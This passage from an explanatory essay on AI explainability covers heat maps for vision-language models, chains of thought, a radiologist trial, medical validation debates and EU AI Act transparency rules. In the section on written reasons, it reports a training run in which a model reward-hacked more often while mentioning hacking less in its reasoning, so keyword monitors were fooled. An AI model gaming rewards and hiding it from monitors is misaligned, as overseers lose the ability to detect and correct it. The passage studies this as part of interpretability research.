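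passage score = log p(answer given the full prompt) − log p(answer given the prompt without the passage)

With 20 passages, this takes 21 runs and gives 20 scores for the whole answer. But it can miss duplicated information, as in the example of the two hospital tags. If two passages of a contract state the same deadline, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, so both score 0.

Shen's method, also called GLIMPSE, explains vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in free text. It works in three steps:

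1. For each word of the answer, it multiplies the attention weights in every layer by their gradients and discards negative results.
2. It carries these products through the layers, giving more weight to later layers and to layers with large gradients.
3. It combines the maps for all the words into one, giving more weight to words that the model was confident about and that relate closely to the question.

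Shen tested it on Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 32 billion parameters, using questions for which at least three people had marked the relevant parts of the picture. Shen scored deletion and insertion by the model's confidence in its original answer. The table shows the results for the top-ranked 30% of each picture and each map's rank correlation with the human maps. TMME is an earlier method that combines attention and gradients, here restricted to the last 12 layers.

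| Map | Correlation with human maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| TMME | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE did better than the other methods on both tests, but the human maps did better still, although the people who made them knew nothing about the network. Shen treats these maps as approximating an ideal explanation. The model may rely on much the same regions as people do, or the tests may partly measure where the answer is rather than what this model used, since covering the part of a picture that contains the answer would lower any competent model's confidence. The shape of the maps may also matter, as it did in the retraining tests.

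Some of GLIMPSE's design choices favour plausibility. Shen compared its settings by how well the maps matched human attention, and removing the extra weight for later layers lowered the correlation from 0.250 to −0.167. An optional step moves relevance from words such as "is" to the content words they belong with, to make the highlighted answer easier to interpret. Shen leaves this step out of the combined map because such words can be decisive for the model.

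Weighting by confidence can also hide mistakes. In one example, the model listed the food in some dishes and included noodles that weren't there. The map for "noodles" highlighted an area that contained nothing like noodles, which might have alerted a reader. But the model's confidence in the word was low, so the word had little weight in the map for the whole answer. Someone checking for invented details would need the maps for individual words.

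In another example, the model wrongly described a men's restroom as unisex. The map highlighted the sinks more than the urinals, and Shen concludes that the model gave the urinals too little weight. But the answer mentioned urinals, so the model had evidently detected them. Shen didn't cover the sinks or the urinals to see whether the answer changed.

GLIMPSE also highlights words in the question, but the deletion and insertion tests covered only image regions, so they provide no evidence that the word highlighting is faithful.

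Neither Shen nor Bastings and colleagues tested whether highlights help a reader catch a model's mistakes. Akula and Zhu (2022) came closer in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They ran experiments on people to measure how much attention maps increased trust in a model and reliance on it, using only tasks where attention weights agreed well with other measures of importance. They concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation, but even an increase in trust would not have shown that readers could tell right answers from wrong ones.

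### Written reasons

Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, often as a chain of thought, which is a series of steps towards an answer. These are easier to follow than a million scores, but they are also part of the model's output. Like a heat map, they can be convincing without describing what produced the answer.

In October 2026, Google reported on a training run that had put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The report measured reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*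 (Cheng, 2026).

Features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. If the number of hacks grew at the same rate, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks then rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

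In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the interpretation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. But training on how the reasoning looked made it less faithful, and tuning heat maps to look plausible carries the same risk.

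Written reasons can still help people make better decisions. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

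Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Part of that gain came from seeing a diagnosis at all, since the gain over radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation was 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2).

GPT-4 itself was also more accurate when it explained its steps (80% of cases) than when it gave a short answer (75%). The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for differences in accuracy. But the researchers found no significant benefit from the steps when they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format.

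The researchers attribute the gain to radiologists' improved ability to judge whether the model was right. The table shows how often, in percent, radiologists adopted the model's diagnosis. For the list, it counts only the first diagnosis.

| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
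|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1 | 81.2 | 25.0 | 30.6 |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7 | 75.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 |
| Step by step | 90.8 | 94.0 | – | 30.4 |

Radiologists overrelied on the model far more with the list than with the steps. But when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they accepted the diagnosis about equally often with the steps (30.4%) and with little or no explanation (30.6%). The table therefore gives little evidence that the steps helped radiologists notice errors they would have missed with a short answer, although the model made its errors on different cases in different formats.

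The experiment counts an explanation as right if it is medically correct, whether or not it describes how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted it at least as often with a wrong step-by-step explanation as with a correct one. In the published example, GPT-4 names the cancer in its first sentence and lists its reasons afterwards. A language model writes its words in order, so those reasons came too late to influence the diagnosis.

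The reasons GPT-4 gives could be useful to a radiologist, who can compare each one with the scan and the patient's history. But a developer can't tell from them whether GPT-4 relied on the scan or only on the written description.

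## Explanation or testing as the ground for deployment

Before a hospital uses a neural network, someone has to judge that it is safe enough. That judgement can rest on tests of how well the network performs, on an explanation of how it reaches its answers, or on both. Researchers have argued for years, mostly in medicine, about how much weight to give each, and legislators have written rules that draw on both approaches.

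### The case for validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that post hoc explanations give doctors false reassurance about individual decisions, and called for relying on validation instead. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument as saying that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not its answer for one patient. The user often can't tell whether the explanation for that patient is sensible and falls back on intuition.

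Health Exec's trade-press report *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes a similar criticism by Babic and colleagues. They argue that the black box still makes the decision, while the user gets a false impression of understanding it better. They call this "ersatz understanding".

Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mainly to images, and they largely concede it for heat maps. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor who sees a kidney in the highlighted area can't know whether the network detected a kidney too. By contrast, each feature in a patient's record has a plain meaning, so if the explanation highlights body mass index and glucose, a doctor may be able to judge whether the answer is reasonable. But this reply is too optimistic about records, where a doctor can mistake a suppressor variable, such as age in the blood pressure example, for a sign of disease.

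*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that doctors tend to interpret explanations causally. They may then trust a model because it agrees with what they already believed, or dismiss a good one because it doesn't. The paper recommends basing trust on validation and on impact studies, which measure whether a model improves decisions. Validation alone can't show whether it does. For example, physicians' diagnoses stayed the same in the emergency department that introduced an accurate COVID-19 network with Grad-CAM maps.

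### Treatments that nobody can explain

Some ethicists go further and argue that medicine has never required explanations of what works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because their theory of cancer implied that this would prevent recurrence, until trials proved the theory wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and retinol to prevent it, and more of them developed the disease and died than in the control group.

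On this view, a hospital that chooses a simpler model over a more accurate one lets patients go undiagnosed for the sake of an explanation with little proven value. The ethicists would still restrict each opaque model to the task for which it has passed tests, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

Two differences between drugs and neural networks weaken the comparison. Doctors can accept a drug they don't understand because trials have tested it on patients, whereas only three of the 1,059 radiology devices cleared in the US had a registered trial. A pill also has the same ingredients in every hospital, but the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues rebuilt did much worse on images from a hospital it had not trained on. Cinà and colleagues instead suggest a comparison with X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because users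 need to understand how the machines can fail.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, dispute the claim about accuracy. A model's accuracy is not the accuracy of the doctors who use it, so a less accurate model that they understand better may do patients more good. The formula from the experiments on decisions shows when this would happen. Suppose doctors accept 90% of correct answers from either of two models:

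| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 8% | 10% |
| Wrong answers the doctors reject | 40% | 70% |
| Doctors' accuracy | 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 86% | 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 88% |

The interpretable model is the better choice if doctors reject more than half of its mistakes. A hospital can't assume they would just because the model is easier to understand. It would need experiments to find out, and heat maps have done poorly in such experiments.

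### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares the critics' low opinion of post hoc explanations but wants to replace the black box, not just validate it. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a tenth of explanations are wrong and users don't know which, they can't trust any of them.

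The last step is too strong, since doctors make good use of laboratory tests with known error rates. But they know those rates because someone has checked the test results against patients' actual conditions, and nobody has a true explanation to check a heat map against.

Rudin also objects that a heat map doesn't show how the network uses the region it highlights. In one example, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see the similarity.

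The main example of a better alternative comes from criminal justice. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that requires more than 130 facts about each person, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. According to Rudin, a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The simpler model is also less prone to clerical mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 2% of forms with two.

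Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. She points out that the graph used to illustrate this trade-off in the announcement of DARPA's explainable AI programme had no units and did not come from any data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by using the results to find and correct faults in the data, which an opaque model would have made harder.

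These examples involve tabular data with meaningful features. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains for images and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but maintains that some forms of it do not reduce accuracy. Cinà and colleagues accept that simpler models sometimes perform worse and would decide case by case whether to use them.

The best-known interpretable design for images is the prototype network. It compares patches of a picture with stored patches from training pictures, called prototypes, and adds up the results:

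score = Σₖ wₖ × (similarity of the best-matching patch to prototype k)

Suppose an X-ray has a similarity of 4 to a patch of pneumonia, which has a weight of 0.5, and a similarity of 1 to a patch of healthy lung, which has a weight of −0.5. The score for pneumonia is (4 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.5) = 1.5. The user sees the matching patches side by side and can follow the sum. Researchers have built a related network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from past cases.

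The sum is faithful because the network computes its score exactly this way, but the highlights may not be. The network compares internal representations of the patches, and each representation can draw on pixels well outside the patch the software outlines. A highlight on the lung could therefore depend partly on a nearby hospital tag. The user also can't see why the network treats two patches as similar. It may be matching their brightness rather than the shape a radiologist notices. Jacovi and Goldberg found a comparable gap in text classifiers that decide from selected words alone. Interpretable design removes the need for a second model that imitates the first, but a developer still has to test the highlights, for instance by changing everything outside the patch and checking whether the similarity stays the same.

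### Failures that nobody thought to test

Defenders of explanations answer the case for validation by pointing out that a test covers only the failures it samples. If a network makes no mistakes of some kind on 3,000 X-rays, the true rate of such mistakes is below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but only for patients and equipment like those in the test.

An accurate model can pass such a test and still be dangerous, as a case from pneumonia care shows. Models trained on hospital records learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate, so more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could safely go home would have sent away people who needed urgent treatment. The researchers chose a less accurate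 but transparent model, in which they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

Supporters of validation reply that the prediction was correct for patients receiving standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for another purpose without testing it for that purpose. This is true, but someone has to realise that the two purposes differ, and it would have been unethical to discover this through a trial that sent asthmatic patients home. Being able to read the weight was an advantage, but the researchers read it directly from the model, so the case supports interpretable models more than heat maps.

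Cinà and colleagues see no need to choose between evaluation and explanation, since every medical model should undergo thorough evaluation anyway. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat. Developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial, or to decide which patient characteristics the trial's groups should share. Doctors could report odd explanations they notice in daily use, and a pattern across many reports might reveal a fault that tests had missed.

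The experiments with planted shortcuts weaken this argument, because people who didn't already suspect a shortcut rarely found it from heat maps. But a map used only to suggest a test can be much less reliable than one used to justify a release. DeGrave and colleagues checked their maps by editing the X-rays, so a wrong map would have wasted only a little of their time. A developer who releases a network because its maps look clean has no such test to catch a wrong map.

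### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for both groups. The dates are now:

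| Provision | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 (right to an explanation) | Annex III, with exceptions | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14 (transparency and human oversight) | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market at the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

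The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to make a system transparent enough for its users to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". However, it makes test results compulsory but not explanations. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it, while they must describe any features that help to explain the output only "where applicable".

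Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct, though it does not mention faithfulness. A provider who writes that a heat map shows what the network used would therefore need evidence for the claim. A heat map could help a system comply, but it can't replace the accuracy figures, and a system could comply without a heat map.

The provision on human oversight, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to override the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. A heat map could count as an interpretation tool, but a misleading one would make it harder for overseers to meet the requirement to interpret output correctly. Even a faithful map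 could work against the provision on automation bias if it made doctors accept more wrong answers, as may have happened with the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment. Article 14 doesn't require providers to measure this effect.

Circuit board inspection, where heat maps have had their clearest success, may fall outside these rules. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, systems used solely for quality control unrelated to safety are not safety components.

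According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people affected by certain decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A network that reads X-rays would normally count as high-risk through Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover, so a patient could not use the article to demand an explanation of the network's diagnosis.

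An applicant refused a loan might be able to demand an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The organisation that made the decision would have to explain, in terms the applicant can understand, what part the system played and what determined the outcome. A list of attribution scores would not be enough, because it does not describe the system's role. The article does not explicitly require an explanation to be faithful to the model, but one that gave the wrong reasons could hardly be meaningful. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, an applicant needs to know the actual reasons for the decision.

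Article 86 may have little effect at present. Before the amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not change it. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems may cover many of those now in use. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical impact, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

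In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen question whether the law should require explainability, since current methods often don't meet the conditions that would justify requiring it. The AI Act partly avoids this objection because it requires understanding but doesn't specify a method. Providers can therefore choose one that persuades people without informing them.

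### Medical devices in the United States and aircraft in Europe

In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. The agencies define transparency as clear communication about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic, meaning how it reached a result. They call for information that its audience can understand, but the words "when available" leave room for a device whose logic nobody can explain. The principles include no test of whether an explanation is faithful. A manufacturer could follow them without providing a heat map, and a heat map alone would not be enough because they also call for information about performance and limitations.

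Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, comes closest to asking for explanations that are both intelligible and faithful. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information, at the right time and level of detail, on how an application produces its results. Such information has to be intelligible to be understandable and at least partly faithful to be reliable, although the definition sets no threshold for faithfulness. A heat map over a camera image of a runway would need evidence that it reflects how the network produced its result and that a pilot can use it in the seconds available.

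The concept paper is non-binding guidance. But the European Union's amending regulation now requires the Commission to take into account the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components.

### Frontier developers

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models decide whether to deploy them mainly by testing them before release and monitoring them afterwards. Nobody has an interpretable model of similar ability or a complete explanation of the existing ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were proving tractable. Such tools now feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet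 consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A fluent translation can be as unfaithful to the model as a sharp heat map, so these tools need the same kind of checking as heat maps.
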